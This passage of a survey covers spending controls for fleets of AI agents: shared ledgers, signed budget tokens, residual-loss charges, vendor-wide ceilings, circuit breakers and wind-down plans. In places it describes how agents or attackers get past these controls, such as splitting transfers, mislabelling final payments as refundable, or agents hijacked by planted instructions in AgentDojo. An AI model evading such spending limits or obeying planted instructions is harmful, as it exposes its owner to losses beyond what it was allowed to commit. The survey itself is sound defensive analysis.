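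They also built a prototype with one process for the ledger and one for the gateway, each with its own database on disk. Over ten scenarios they killed a process nine times, mostly just before or just after it saved a change. An independent checker found no errors in any scenario, and it did catch a version that refunded money after a timeout. The prototype did not transfer money between ledgers or merge budgets, and no real payment provider took part. Both researchers work for Accentrust, a company that develops controls for agents, and they have not released the test code. The main support for quarantine is the argument about timeouts, which anyone can check without the code.

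### Budgets written into signed tokens

Letting each agent carry its own budget would be simpler than having services consult a ledger. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which gives each agent a signed authorisation token, a digital pass unrelated to the text tokens that model providers bill for. An agent that delegates work adds a signed entry to the pass, naming the sub-agent and narrowing its permissions. In one example, an orchestrating agent with a budget of $5.00 gives a research agent $0.50, and the research agent gives a helper $0.10.

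A service can check all the signatures on the helper's pass without contacting a central server. In a test with real model calls, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took about 2.7 seconds. The check is this fast partly because it keeps no running total, so the pass still shows 10 cents after the helper has spent the money. Prakash states that the budget is a ceiling for each token and not a balance, and leaves total spending to the software that runs the agents.

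The helper could therefore use the same pass for 100 searches at 3 cents each and spend $3. The orchestrator could also sign twenty passes for 50 cents each, worth $10 in total, twice its $5.00 budget. Each would be valid because the check compares a pass's budget only with the one above it, and a service that receives one pass has no information about the other nineteen. Ye and Tan's rule would at least add up the shares. Prakash recommends that passes expire in less than an hour, which limits how long an agent can overspend but not how much.

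Prakash ran 600 attacks of six kinds against the protocol, including forged passes and attempts to widen permissions, and the protocol rejected all of them. None of the six kinds involved spending too much with a valid pass, so the results are not evidence that the protocol keeps an agent solvent. A pass can still be useful alongside a ledger, because it identifies who is asking and on whose behalf.

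### Budgets that can only shrink

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, adds a record of what the agents have already done. Software outside the model sets six ceilings for each session, covering computing cost, irreversible actions, the depth of delegation, the sensitivity of data, the combination of different domains, and "blast radius", a score for the damage an agent could do. A sub-agent's ceilings cannot be higher than its parent's, and whatever the parent has already used counts against the sub-agent from the start. By default, each delegation also lowers the ceiling on blast radius to 0.7 of its previous value.

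For example, a parent with a ceiling of $100 that has spent $20 has $80 left. Its sub-agent gets a ceiling of $70, but the parent's $20 counts against it, so the sub-agent can spend $50. If that sub-agent delegates before spending anything, the next agent has a ceiling of $49 and can spend $29. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can affect never grows from parent to sub-agent, so an attacker who takes over an agent far down the chain can affect only the resources that agent could. The default factor of 0.7 also makes long chains impractical, because after five delegations the ceiling is only 17 per cent of the original.

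Muruaga tested 99 chains of two to eight delegations, and the software made the expected decision in every case. In a separate test, the software blocked an agent's attempt to make three transfers under a ceiling of two.

The proof compares each agent's limit with its parent's but does not add up the limits of agents that share a parent. Two sub-agents of the parent above could each have $50 left to spend. With $20 already spent, the total could reach $120 under a $100 ceiling, unless the software counts both agents against one total and checks their actions one at a time. The record also covers only a single session. In one of Muruaga's tests, an attacker read data in one session and sent it out in another, and the software allowed both steps. If a spending ceiling works this way, its count resets to zero with every new session, so an agent that can open sessions freely has no overall limit.

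## Adding up the exposure of many agents

If a company lets each of 50 purchasing agents place orders of up to $50,000, the agents can spend $2.5 million by ordering once each. Each check compares a single order with the $50,000 limit, so it can approve the order even if the other 49 agents have already spent all the company can afford. A daily limit for each agent has the same problem, because the fleet can still spend 50 times that limit in a day.

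If the company can bear $250,000, fixed shares of $5,000 would keep the agents' total exposure within that amount, but no agent could then place a $15,000 order. Individual limits high enough to be useful are therefore safe only if the agents don't all buy at once, which they could do after an alert that a supplier is about to raise its prices.

### The purchasing simulation

Mohammadi, whose admission algorithm checks each action against several ledgers at once, simulated this case. Fifty agents each buy for one product line. An agent may order up to $50,000 at a time, and a second limit restricts how often it may order. The median proposed order is about $15,000. The company tolerates $250,000 of exposure over a trading day, which the simulation divides into 1,000 steps. In a quiet step, each agent has a 0.05 per cent chance of proposing an order. After a price alert, the chance rises to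 5 per cent for 50 steps. The fleet therefore proposes about 24 orders in the 950 quiet steps and 125 in the 50 steps after the alert.

An order's exposure is less than its price because the company can usually recover some of the money through refunds and cancellations. The simulation draws the recovered share at random for each order, with an average of 75 per cent. The residual loss is the part of the price that is not recovered. A run counts as an overdraw if residual losses that nobody specifically approved exceed $250,000.

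With individual limits alone, the checks approved every order and the fleet overdrew in all 300 runs. Exposure averaged 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000. With a shared budget, the fleet overdrew in none of the 300 runs, which puts the true rate below 1.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Exposure averaged 0.48 times the tolerance, or $120,000, because the budget blocked most of the orders that followed the alert.

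Mohammadi then varied the number of agents and kept the tolerance at $250,000. Under individual limits, exposure stayed within the tolerance for ten agents but reached 9.7 times the tolerance for 200 and 48 times for 1,000. The last figure is less dramatic than it looks, because it is simply 20 times the result for 50 agents and a company with 1,000 purchasing agents could probably bear a loss of more than $250,000. Exposure under individual limits grew in proportion to the number of agents, while under the shared budget it stayed near 0.48 times the tolerance however many agents there were.

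The shared budget also limits an attacker who splits one large transfer into many small ones. In the simulation, attackers moved the full $1.5 million past the individual limits this way. With the shared budget, they moved only $459,000, however finely they split it, because the small charges add up to the same total as one large one. Restricting each agent to 5 per cent of the budget reduced the amount to $200,000. Mohammadi also tried replacing the budget with a circuit breaker that monitored losses, but the fleet still overdrew.

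### Charging for the loss that remains

The safest charge for a metered call is the most that the call could cost. For a purchase, that would be the full price. Mohammadi instead charges a high quantile of the residual loss, meaning an amount that the loss exceeds only rarely:

charge = 95th percentile of *v*(1 − *r*) = 0.52*v*

*v* is the price of the order and *r* is the share the company recovers. In the simulation, *r* follows a Beta distribution with parameters 6 and 2. The company loses 25 per cent of the price on average, but it loses more than 52 per cent in one order out of twenty, which is the source of the 0.52 factor.

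Suppose the ledger stands at $235,000 and an agent proposes a $20,000 order. The charge is $10,400, which brings the total to $245,400, so the governor allows the order. The governor then refuses another agent's $15,000 order because the $7,800 charge would bring the total to $253,200. If the company later cancels the first order and recovers the average share, it gets $15,000 back and loses $5,000, about half of the $10,400 charge.

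Since one order in twenty loses more than its charge, the ledger no longer guarantees that losses stay within the limit. It relies on large and small losses averaging out. Suppose 30 orders of $16,000 fill the budget, with charges totaling $249,600. Their expected total loss is $120,000, which matches the simulation's average. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the total is only about $13,000, so an overdraw would require a total loss ten standard deviations above the average. The absence of overdraws in 300 runs therefore follows almost entirely from assuming that the losses are independent and that the charges come from the same distribution as the losses. A real company would have to estimate that distribution.

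In finance, the 95th-percentile loss is called value-at-risk. Critics object that it ignores the size of losses beyond the percentile, and that the value-at-risk of two positions together can exceed the sum of their separate values. For example, a purchase with a 4 per cent chance of losing $10,000 has a value-at-risk of zero, so the ledger would charge nothing for it. Two such purchases, if independent, have a 7.8 per cent chance of losing at least $10,000, so their combined value-at-risk is $10,000. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases, avoids both problems, and the ledger would charge $8,000 for each purchase if it used this measure. Mohammadi chose value-at-risk because operators know it and it takes little compute to simulate, but notes that the ledger would also work with expected shortfall.

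Changing the measure may not be enough for an agent that makes a series of decisions. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues against repeating a one-period calculation before each action, because the results at one step can conflict with those at the next. It calls for a measure that covers the whole sequence. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a related approach in which each action draws on a reserve. If the reserve can no longer cover an action, the agent takes a safe default agreed in advance or refers the decision to a person. However, each reserve covers only one agent's run, so fifty such reserves leave the same gap as fifty spending caps.

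### Counting the full price instead

A simpler shared budget charges every order at face value. Mohammadi compared this method with a ledger that charges each type of order by its residual loss, using a mixture of refundable and final purchases. The ledger allowed 1.8 times as much business as the face-value cap and 1.7 times as much as the best cap that used one percentile for all types. The advantage shrank to 1.2 times as the types became more alike.

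Mohammadi considers a face-value cap safe only when it is "uselessly conservative". That seems too harsh for a cap that still allowed more than half as much business. A face-value cap also prevents overdrafts no matter how wrong the refund estimates are, as long as no order can cost more than its price.

Cash is another reason to track the full price. The 30 orders above could produce $480,000 in invoices before any refund arrives. A company with $250,000 available could not pay them on time, even if it eventually lost only $120,000. O'Neil's escrow rule ignores income that might not arrive, such as a refund. To avoid both forms of insolvency, an owner therefore needs to compare total full prices with cash and committed credit, and total residual losses with what the owner can afford to lose.

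### When the charges are wrong

Mohammadi tested several ways in which a shared budget can fail, again with 300 runs for each.

| Setting | Runs that overdrew |
|---|---|
| Correct charges, budget equal to the tolerance | 0% |
| Charges at half the correct level | 32% |
| Correct charges, budget at twice the tolerance | 33% |
| Final transfers labelled as refundable | 77% |
| Shared shock that cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
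| The same shock, with charges raised after five steps | 39% |

Halving the charges and doubling the budget produce nearly identical results because both allow 60 orders of $16,000 instead of 30. The expected loss rises to $240,000, so ordinary variation pushes the actual loss past $250,000 about a third of the time.

When charges were four times the correct level, the budget let through only 5 per cent of the value that agents proposed. People notice charges that are too high because the governor refuses their orders, but when charges are too low, the ledger looks normal until the losses arrive. Mohammadi therefore recommends setting a charge too high rather than too low when its correct level is uncertain.

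In the mislabelling test, a group of agents passed off final transfers as refundable ones, and the lower charges for refundable transfers let them move $1.0 million. The 77 per cent shows how much depends on the trusted registry that sets each action's type. Even if the ledger adds correctly, agents can overdraw when an engineer has registered a final payment as refundable.

The shared shock is harder to guard against because nobody has made a mistake about any single order. The event that makes the agents buy also makes their purchases harder to undo. A supplier might accept one cancellation but refuse most of fifty that arrive together. In the example of 30 orders, the ledger charges $8,320 for each. An ordinary order loses $4,000 on average, but one affected by the shock loses $12,000. Once 17 of the 30 are affected, the expected loss is $256,000, while the ledger still shows $249,600.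 In the simulation, 59 per cent of runs overdrew in this way without the ledger ever exceeding its limit.

A governor could raise its charges when it detects the shock, but it would have to do so almost immediately. After the alert, the fleet proposes about 2.5 orders per step, so within ten steps it has proposed 25, nearly as many as the budget can cover. A delay of five steps still led to overdraws in 39 per cent of runs, and a delay of ten was no better than having no detector.

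Mohammadi suggests grouping workflows that depend on the same event and raising the charge for each further order in the group. An engineer could declare the groups in advance, or the governor could infer them from a sudden run of similar proposals. Declaring them avoids waiting for such a run but works only for connections that someone has foreseen. Mohammadi tested neither version and says the main open problem is how to set prices that account for this dependence.

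### Whether agents act alike

The simulation assumes that one alert will affect all the agents. To check this, Mohammadi analysed 38,452 trajectories (records of an agent's steps through a task) from two public benchmarks. τ-bench tests agents that use tools to help a user, and AgentDojo tests whether instructions planted in an agent's data can hijack it. About 22 per cent of the tool calls were external actions such as payments, refunds, deletions and messages.

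τ-bench contained 165 tasks with at least three attempts each. Mohammadi treated the attempts at one task as a fleet whose members had all met the same situation, and compared their external actions with what chance would produce if the task made no difference. For some actions, the agreement was as much as 198 standard deviations above chance. This is weaker evidence than the number suggests. Agents that receive the same task ought to do similar things, and with thousands of records even a modest tendency can lie many standard deviations from chance.

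The AgentDojo result is closer to the purchasing fleet because the agents were working on different tasks when they encountered the same planted instruction. Mohammadi examined 35 such instructions, each with at least 20 runs. On average, 84 per cent of the agents that encountered an instruction took the same external action, and the lowest share for any instruction was 48 per cent. One message can therefore lead agents with different tasks to take the same action. But these agents ran separately, and the messages were attacks rather than business news. The records also contain no cases of refunds failing together, which caused the overdraws in the shared-shock test.

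Financial experiments provide a way to measure how much such agreement matters. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and then measured how closely the remaining parts moved together. For *N* agents with an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average is:

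(1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *N* + *ρσ*²

*σ*² is the variance for one agent. The first term shrinks as the fleet grows, but the second stays the same. In the experiment, *σ*² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so *ρ* was nearly one half. Ten agents would have a variance of about 0.011, and a thousand would still have 0.010. If the thousand were independent, the variance would be only 0.00002.

If losses on the 30 orders were correlated to the same degree, the standard deviation of their total would be about $49,000 instead of $13,000. The total needed to overdraw the shared budget would then be less than three standard deviations above the average instead of ten. These figures are only illustrative, because Ross and colleagues measured trading decisions, not refunds.

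In the simulated market, agreement among the models helped when their information was accurate, and adding more models brought the price closer to the asset's true value. When they all read the same misleading commentary, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. For a company's solvency, though, agreement can be dangerous even when the agents are right, because fifty sensible purchases can together cost more than the company can pay.

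*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. It also cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their input, and notes that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets. Both findings can be true, because agents that never imitate each other will still buy together if they all receive the same alert and draw the same conclusion from it.

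### Ceilings for agents that share a model vendor

If agents built on the same model make the same mistakes, an owner could give them a joint limit. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose this for agents that deal with customers, such as those that issue refunds. Each agent has a ceiling per action, and a person must approve anything larger. A second ceiling limits the total over a moving period:

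sum of *v*(*a*) over all actions *a* from *t* − Δ to *t* ≤ *K*

Here *v*(*a*) is the value of an action, Δ is the length of the period and *K* is the ceiling. If the total exceeds *K*, the agent may not act on its own again until someone has reviewed it. Aldridge and Krawciw add that owners should monitor the total across all agents that share a model vendor, because a vendor update could change all of them at once.

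For example, an owner might let each of 20 refund agents pay up to $200 per refund and $5,000 in any 24 hours. If an update makes all 20 overpay, they can pay out $100,000 in a day without any exceeding its own ceiling. A joint ceiling of $30,000 would stop them much earlier. Aldridge and Krawciw do not test the proposal or say how large the joint ceiling should be.

A rolling ceiling limits how fast the agents spend but not how much the owner owes. Actions drop out of the total after 24 hours, whether or not the owner has paid for them. An agent that stays within $5,000 a day can create $150,000 of obligations in a month, so the owner still needs a ledger that keeps each obligation until somebody settles it.

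The evidence for grouping agents by vendor is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models in three data sets, the largest covering 349 models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they shared a developer or an architecture. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of a shared provider, but they had only 21 pairs, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Both studies found that more capable models resemble each other more. A vendor ceiling would therefore help with a faulty update, but it would miss a reaction shared by strong models from several vendors. It works better as an extra limit inside a ceiling for the whole fleet than as a substitute for one.

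Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, show mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that a fleet built on one model has a minimum expected shortfall that does not fall as the fleet grows. They recommend limiting dependence on any single model before problems occur, and describe their numbers as illustrative. However, if the best models from different vendors tend to fail together, switching vendors will remove less of this risk than an owner might hope.

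Insurers have the same problem on a larger scale. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It identifies customers' reliance on a few foundation models as the clearest new difficulty, because one failure could cause claims from many customers at once. The paper cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who warned that insurers may absorb a very large loss at one customer but cannot readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". A limit on each policy does not solve that problem, just as a limit on each agent does not protect a fleet's owner.

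### What deployed products add up

All the evidence that a residual-loss budget protects a fleet comes from simulation, and no vendor appears to document a deployed system that uses one. Several products implement parts of such a budget, and most of these control payments from cryptocurrency wallets, where a mistaken transfer usually cannot be reversed.

The products differ first in whose spending they add together. Ripple applies each limit to a single wallet and offers no limit for a whole organisation. Fireblocks lets the owner choose between separate and combined limits, as described in its *Policy rule parameters*. If three users each have a limit of $1 million in four hours, they can move $3 million between them, or only $1 million if the owner selects the accumulated option. In *Policies are an important security tool*, Fireblocks gives the example of a $15 million cap on all transfers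 over 12 hours, and recommends such totals as a defence against users who split large transactions. These totals count the face value of transfers and exclude calls to smart contracts, the programs that run on a blockchain.

For fleets of agents that make payments, Fireblocks recommends giving each agent or team its own vault with a small balance. Because an agent cannot spend more than its vault holds, the sum of the balances caps the fleet's spending until somebody adds money. Like any fixed division of a budget, this can leave money idle.

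Other products keep a shared total that can fail under load or during an outage. Privy lets several spending policies draw on one rolling total but updates it only after signing a transaction, which leaves it open to the race between agents that Khan reproduced. Privy describes the feature as disaster prevention, not strict enforcement. Lens' *Spending Controls* describes monthly limits for an agent, its team and the whole organisation, but they cover only payments for model use. If the budget service is unavailable, Lens allows the request.

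Fordefi's *Rule Conditions and Actions* describes the closest match to a fleet ledger. An organisation can cap its users' combined spending at, for example, $100,000 a day. Fordefi counts a transaction as soon as a user creates it, using a simulation to estimate the amount. It replaces the estimate with the actual amount when the transaction completes, or restores the money to the limit if the user cancels. This applies the cycle of reserving, confirming and cancelling to a whole organisation. The count restarts at midnight, so users can spend $100,000 just before midnight and another $100,000 just after.

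Fordefi's daily total uses net amounts, the value that leaves a wallet minus the value that enters it. A swap of $100 in one currency for $99.99 in another counts as one cent. A loan of $1 million counts as almost nothing, because the borrowed money and the new debt cancel out. The net figure is a fair measure of what the owner has lost so far, but not of what the owner could still lose if the borrowed asset falls in value or an agent spends it. Fordefi advises owners to limit loans with a separate cap on each transaction. But under a cap of $10,000, fifty agents could each take out one loan of that size and leave their owner with $500,000 of debt while the daily total stayed near zero.

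## Circuit breakers: what trips them, what they stop and what is still owed

A ledger can refuse an action only if someone has assigned a charge to that action beforehand. Some losses appear later, for example when a borrowed asset falls in value. A circuit breaker can limit further losses of this kind because it reacts to what happens while the agent works.

### Running, halted and trial restart

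Software engineers usually build a breaker as a machine with three states.

| State | What the agent may do | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Anything the governor would otherwise allow | The signal crosses the threshold |
| Halted | Nothing, or only actions that reduce exposure | Someone with authority resets the breaker |
| Trial restart | A few actions under a small cap | The breaker returns to running if they go well and to halted if they don't |

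The agent must not be able to change the circuit breaker's state. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, built an agent designed to run forever with simulated costs, and four ways to stop it: an external switch, a spending ceiling, a pause for human approval and a detector for persistent loops. The switch is a flag that the agent reads before each action but cannot write. In the first experiment's code, the agent keeps running if the flag is missing, so accidentally deleting the flag would disable the switch. The post itself recommends controls that fail closed, which means they block the agent when something breaks.

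The breaker's state also has to survive a crash. If it is kept only in the agent's memory, an agent that crashes and restarts comes back in the running state with its counters at zero. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) describes an agent that repairs programs for AI chips and avoids this problem by keeping all its counters in a permanent log. A fleet needs one shared state that changes in a single step. Otherwise, fifty agents could all read "trial restart" at the same moment and each take the one action the trial allows.

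### Five signals that can trip a breaker

Total spending is the simplest trigger, but it trips late if a loop starts when most of the budget is still left.

A breaker can react sooner if it tracks the spending rate, which is the amount spent in the last minute or hour. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* recommends alarms at two and three standard deviations from an agent's normal pattern, with separate detectors for sudden jumps in token use and for bursts of tool calls. A new agent has no normal pattern yet, so its owner has to guess the threshold.

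Realised loss is money already lost, such as a refund a supplier has refused or a fall in the price of something the agent bought. It is the most direct measure of damage but also the slowest, because the owner can lose money on a purchase only after the agent has committed to it.

Repeated actions can reveal a fault when the agent has spent only a few cents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends halting a loop if the agent's last three outputs, or the last three states of its files, are identical. The program compares hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the text. This check takes little computation, but a stuck agent can pass it by accident, since changing one character produces a different hash. The guide therefore also suggests tracking the size of the agent's edits, which shrinks toward zero when the agent is stuck, though it may also shrink when the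 agent has nearly finished.

*DeLoop* (2026) compares agent runs that contain loops with runs that don't. On the benchmark CodeGym, the small model Qwen3-8B took 10.5 more actions on average in looping runs, and its transcripts were 11,000 tokens longer. It failed 85 per cent of looping runs and 68 per cent of the others. The gap was wider for the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed 48 per cent of looping runs and 12 per cent of the others. Difficult tasks may cause both the loops and the failures, so breaking a loop would not necessarily save the run. The agents also worked from compressed summaries of their own history, which may have made them repeat steps they had forgotten. The most important result for a breaker is probably that 52 per cent of Gemini's looping runs still succeeded, because a breaker that halted every run at its first repeated action would have stopped all of those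 runs before they finished.

Of the five signals, only the number of calls in flight can show a sudden expansion before any call finishes. If an agent starts 500 sub-agents at once, recorded spending is still zero, but the owner is already committed to paying for 500 calls.

Many agent frameworks also have simpler limits on turns, retries and running time. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) explains that a loop can continue forever if none of these limits covers the path it follows. For example, a limit of three retries for a search tool does not stop two agents that keep sending each other questions.

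### TokenOps: steer first, then halt

Microsoft's TokenOps combines several of these triggers. It wraps each model and tool call in ordinary code that can change or refuse the call. No language model takes part in the decision, because Microsoft did not want the agent to help decide whether it should stop. The code applies ten policies:

| Policy | Trips when | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cost budget | The run's spending reaches its cap | Halt |
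| Worst case before a call | The next call could cost more than remains | Shorten the output or halt |
| Cost guard | Spending passes about 80% of the budget | Use a cheaper model or shorter prompt, once per run |
| Step cap | The run makes too many calls | Halt |
| Progress guard | The same action and result keep repeating | Insert a correction, then halt |
| Output runaway | The model's text repeats itself | Cancel the call and retry a limited number of times |
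| Tool fix | The agent calls a tool incorrectly | Return an error, then halt if it happens again |
| Context compaction | The prompt nears its maximum length | Remove duplicate text |
| Tool output cap | A tool returns too much data | Store the data and return a reference |
| Concurrency cap | Too many calls are in flight | Queue or reject new calls |

Five of the ten TokenOps policies can halt a run, and TokenOps then rejects every later call until an operator resumes the run. The other five only change, delay or reject individual calls. None of the policies tracks spending rate or realised loss, so TokenOps suits metered calls better than purchases or trades.

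TokenOps tries to steer a run before halting it, because halting a legitimate run would cause the kind of outage the owner wanted to avoid. In one test, Microsoft gave a research agent search results with missing text and hidden prices, and the agent kept searching. At about 80 per cent of the budget, TokenOps switched the agent to a cheaper model and told it to answer from what it had. TokenOps then shortened the next call's output, because the full output could have cost more than the remaining budget. The agent still reached the cap, and TokenOps halted it. The log records which policy ended the run and which calls led up to that, which helps whoever decides whether to restart the agent.

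Steering failed to prevent a halt in that example, but there is better evidence for it elsewhere. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) tests budget controls on 217 questions that tend to send agents into loops. Without the controls, 32 runs ended with no answer, mostly because they ran out of budget. With the controls, which included a forced answer at the limit, every run produced an answer. Accuracy rose from 35.0 to 43.8 per cent, and average token use fell by about 12 per cent. The method works because a rough answer about a video is better than none, but an agent that has paid for half of a shipment cannot complete the purchase with a best guess.

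Microsoft tested TokenOps in 27 trials with the agent frameworks browser-use and MetaGPT and compared it with no control. Average spending per run fell 78.9 per cent, from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents. The number of runs that succeeded within the cap rose from 18 to 26.

Those results show that TokenOps can reduce spending, but Microsoft did not test a plain cap, which might have achieved much of the same saving. A run that completed its task after passing the cap would count as a failure, so the increase from 18 to 26 may partly reflect lower spending rather than more finished work. Microsoft also gives no figures for the quality of the answers, although switching to a cheaper model could easily make them worse.

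Microsoft has not yet reported how often TokenOps wrongly halts a run. One of the 27 governed runs did not succeed within the cap, and Microsoft does not explain why. Even if TokenOps wrongly halted none of the 27, the true rate of wrong halts could still be as high as about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### How far spending runs past the threshold

A breaker that reads spending after the fact always stops late. The amount by which spending passes the threshold is the overshoot:

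overshoot = *s*(*d* + *h*) + *F*

*s* is the spending rate, *d* is the delay before the breaker detects that spending has crossed the threshold, and *h* is the time it takes to stop the agent. *F* is the cost of outstanding commitments that stopping the agent cannot cancel.

The accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in under an hour spent an average of at least $833 a minute. If its breaker had relied on billing data that arrived 15 minutes late, and stopping the agent had taken one more minute, those 16 minutes would have cost about $13,300. If each call lasted ten seconds, about 42 calls would still have been running when the agent was stopped, adding another $140. With a breaker set to trip at $500, the agent would have overshot the limit by nearly $13,500 and left its owner owing about $14,000.

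Real billing delays are at least this long. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* puts the delay of its spend caps at about ten minutes, and the customer must pay for anything used in that time. At $833 a minute, this agent would owe more than $8,000 for those ten minutes. Google Cloud suggests setting the budget "slightly below your absolute limit", but that margin would not have covered the $8,000 unless the agent's limit was very large.

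AWS is slower still, because its budget controls act on billing data that can be up to 24 hours old, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 in one day after attackers stole its access keys and used them to call Claude models. A lower threshold would hardly have helped, because the attackers could spend all of that money before the budget control had any data to act on.

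To protect a limit *L*, the owner has to set the threshold at *L* minus the overshoot. For the accounting agent, a $20,000 limit would require a threshold of about $6,500. No threshold could protect a $10,000 limit, because the overshoot is larger than the limit. The owner would have to shorten the delay or slow the agent down.

A breaker can shorten the delay by watching actions instead of bills. InfoQ points out that AWS's activity log shows within minutes that someone has started a machine or called a model, though the cost may not appear until the next day. The breaker can multiply those actions by their known prices and trip long before the bill arrives. The owner can also cap the spending rate. A cap of $50 a minute would limit spending during the 16-minute delay to $800.

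The formula assumes a steady rate, so it underestimates when spending accelerates. If an agent starts at $100 a minute and doubles its rate every five minutes, it spends about $5,000 in 15 minutes, compared with $1,500 at a steady rate. Spending can grow this way when agents create sub-agents that create more of their own.

Mohammadi tested a breaker in the purchasing simulation. It halted the whole fleet when observed losses reached the company's tolerance of $250,000.

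| Control | Average exposure, relative to tolerance |
|---|---|
| Individual limits only | 2.4 times |
| Breaker with a 50-step delay | 2.2 times |
| Breaker with instant observation | 1.03 times |
| Shared budget with reservations | 0.48 times |

With instant observation, the breaker overshot by about $7,500, less than the loss on two average orders. It overshot because it could detect a loss only after an agent had committed to the order. With a 50-step delay, the breaker was almost useless because the rush of orders also lasted 50 steps, and most had gone through by the time it tripped.

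A reservation avoids this overshoot because it has no detection delay and its total already includes orders in flight. A breaker is still useful because it can stop further orders if actions turn out to cost more than their charges. But an owner who relies on the breaker alone has to accept an overshoot, however carefully they choose the threshold.

### What a halt leaves behind

When a breaker trips, the agent stops creating new obligations, but the owner still has to meet the old ones, and some may keep growing. Google Cloud's *Resolve Cloud Billing issues* warns that machines may run for a short time after the company suspends an account, and that the customer owes the charges for that time. IT Brief UK reports that Google's spend caps also do not stop charges for reserved model capacity or for committed-use discounts, where a customer promises a certain amount of use in return for a lower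 price. If an agent signs a one-year commitment at $2,000 a month, halting the agent the next day still leaves a debt of $24,000.

Stopping an agent may not stop what it has started. The DN42 agent chose five large AWS machines for its scan, along with other services, and then repeatedly applied the same setup template, which duplicated them. If the operator had shut down only the agent, those machines would have kept costing money. AWS later reduced the bill from $6,531.30 to $1,894, according to InfoQ, but an owner can't count on such a discount when working out beforehand how much they can pay.

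Purchases and trades are harder to stop cleanly. An order the agent has already placed may go through after the halt. If the agent has taken $30,000 from customers for goods it has not yet bought, its owner still owes them the goods or a refund. In trading, a halt can leave an unhedged position, an asset without the offsetting trade meant to protect it against price changes.

Suppose an agent buys $500,000 of shares and is about to sell matching futures, which would offset nearly all of any gain or loss on the shares. If a breaker trips between the two trades, the owner bears the full risk of the shares. If the share price then rises or falls by 4 per cent before anyone responds, the owner gains or loses $20,000.

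In 2012, an attempt to stop a faulty trading system at Knight Capital increased the loss, according to a 2013 US Securities and Exchange Commission order against the firm. Old code on one of Knight's eight servers was sending out unwanted orders. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the other seven servers, where it worked correctly. Those servers still had the old code, and customer orders now activated it there too. When the trading stopped, Knight held several billion dollars in unwanted positions, and it eventually lost more than $460 million.

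Knight's failed repair shows the value of a stop that people have tested in advance and can use without changing code during an emergency. It does not show that Knight should have let the program run, because the failure came from a repair rather than a clean halt. Similar cases with language-model agents are hard to find, perhaps because most published overruns involve metered services, where stopping rarely increases the bill.

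### Full stop, reducing exposure and winding down

A full stop refuses every action. This is usually the right choice for an agent that only makes metered calls, but its scope matters. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* describes a stop that shuts down every service in a project, including the free ones. The newer spend caps are narrower and pause new requests to the selected services, according to the *Cloud Billing release notes*. Google Cloud advertises them as protection "without deleting resources".

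Mohammadi's simulation also illustrates the benefit of stopping a single workflow rather than the whole fleet. When one faulty workflow could use up the fleet's entire budget, a healthy workflow sharing that budget completed 48 per cent of its work. Capping each workflow at 60 per cent of the total budget raised that to 89 per cent.

A full stop also blocks actions that would reduce what the owner owes. Suppose the agent has an open order for $10,000 that it could cancel for a $500 fee. A governor that blocks all spending would block the fee and leave the owner committed to the full price. In a mode that permits only actions that reduce exposure, the governor compares total exposure before and after each action and allows the cancellation, because exposure falls from $10,000 to $500.

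That comparison has to include everything the owner holds. In the share example, selling the futures looks like a new trade, but it protects the owner against a fall in the shares. If both trades had gone through, closing just one would look like a reduction but bring the risk back. It is also unwise to let a malfunctioning agent choose which positions to close. A person or a simple program can do that instead.

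An orderly wind-down goes further and follows a plan: cancel open orders, return rented machines, complete or refund half-finished contracts and sell what remains. All of this can cost money, and a governor that has allowed spending right up to the limit has none left for it. The owner can set that money aside by adding a term to the governor's inequality:

*O* + *R* + *c* + *W* ≤ *C*

*O*, *R*, *c* and *C* still stand for unpaid obligations, reservations, the next charge and capacity. *W* is the most it could cost to wind everything down after the next action. Suppose capacity is $100,000, obligations and reservations total $80,000, and the agent proposes a $12,000 purchase. The purchase satisfies the ordinary inequality because it brings the total to $92,000. But if cancelling all open commitments afterwards could cost $9,000, the total becomes $101,000 and the governor refuses the purchase.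 Reserving *W* leaves less money for ordinary work, and the wind-down may still fail if market conditions are bad or a supplier refuses to cooperate. For an agent that only makes metered calls, *W* is close to zero and stopping the agent completely is enough.

Another option, which AWS recommends, is to slow agents down gradually so that they can keep working. This reduces the overshoot, but if the agent is stuck, it only postpones the problem. At a tenth of its original speed, the accounting agent would still have spent $120,000 a day. Throttling therefore also needs a hard cap.

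### Who may restart the agent

Under TokenOps, only an operator can resume a halted run. Google is less clear about its spend caps. Its release notes say usage stays paused until the customer lifts the cap, while Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says the pause lasts until the budget period ends unless the customer lifts it earlier. If usage resumes with the new month, a faulty agent could resume too, before anyone has looked at it.

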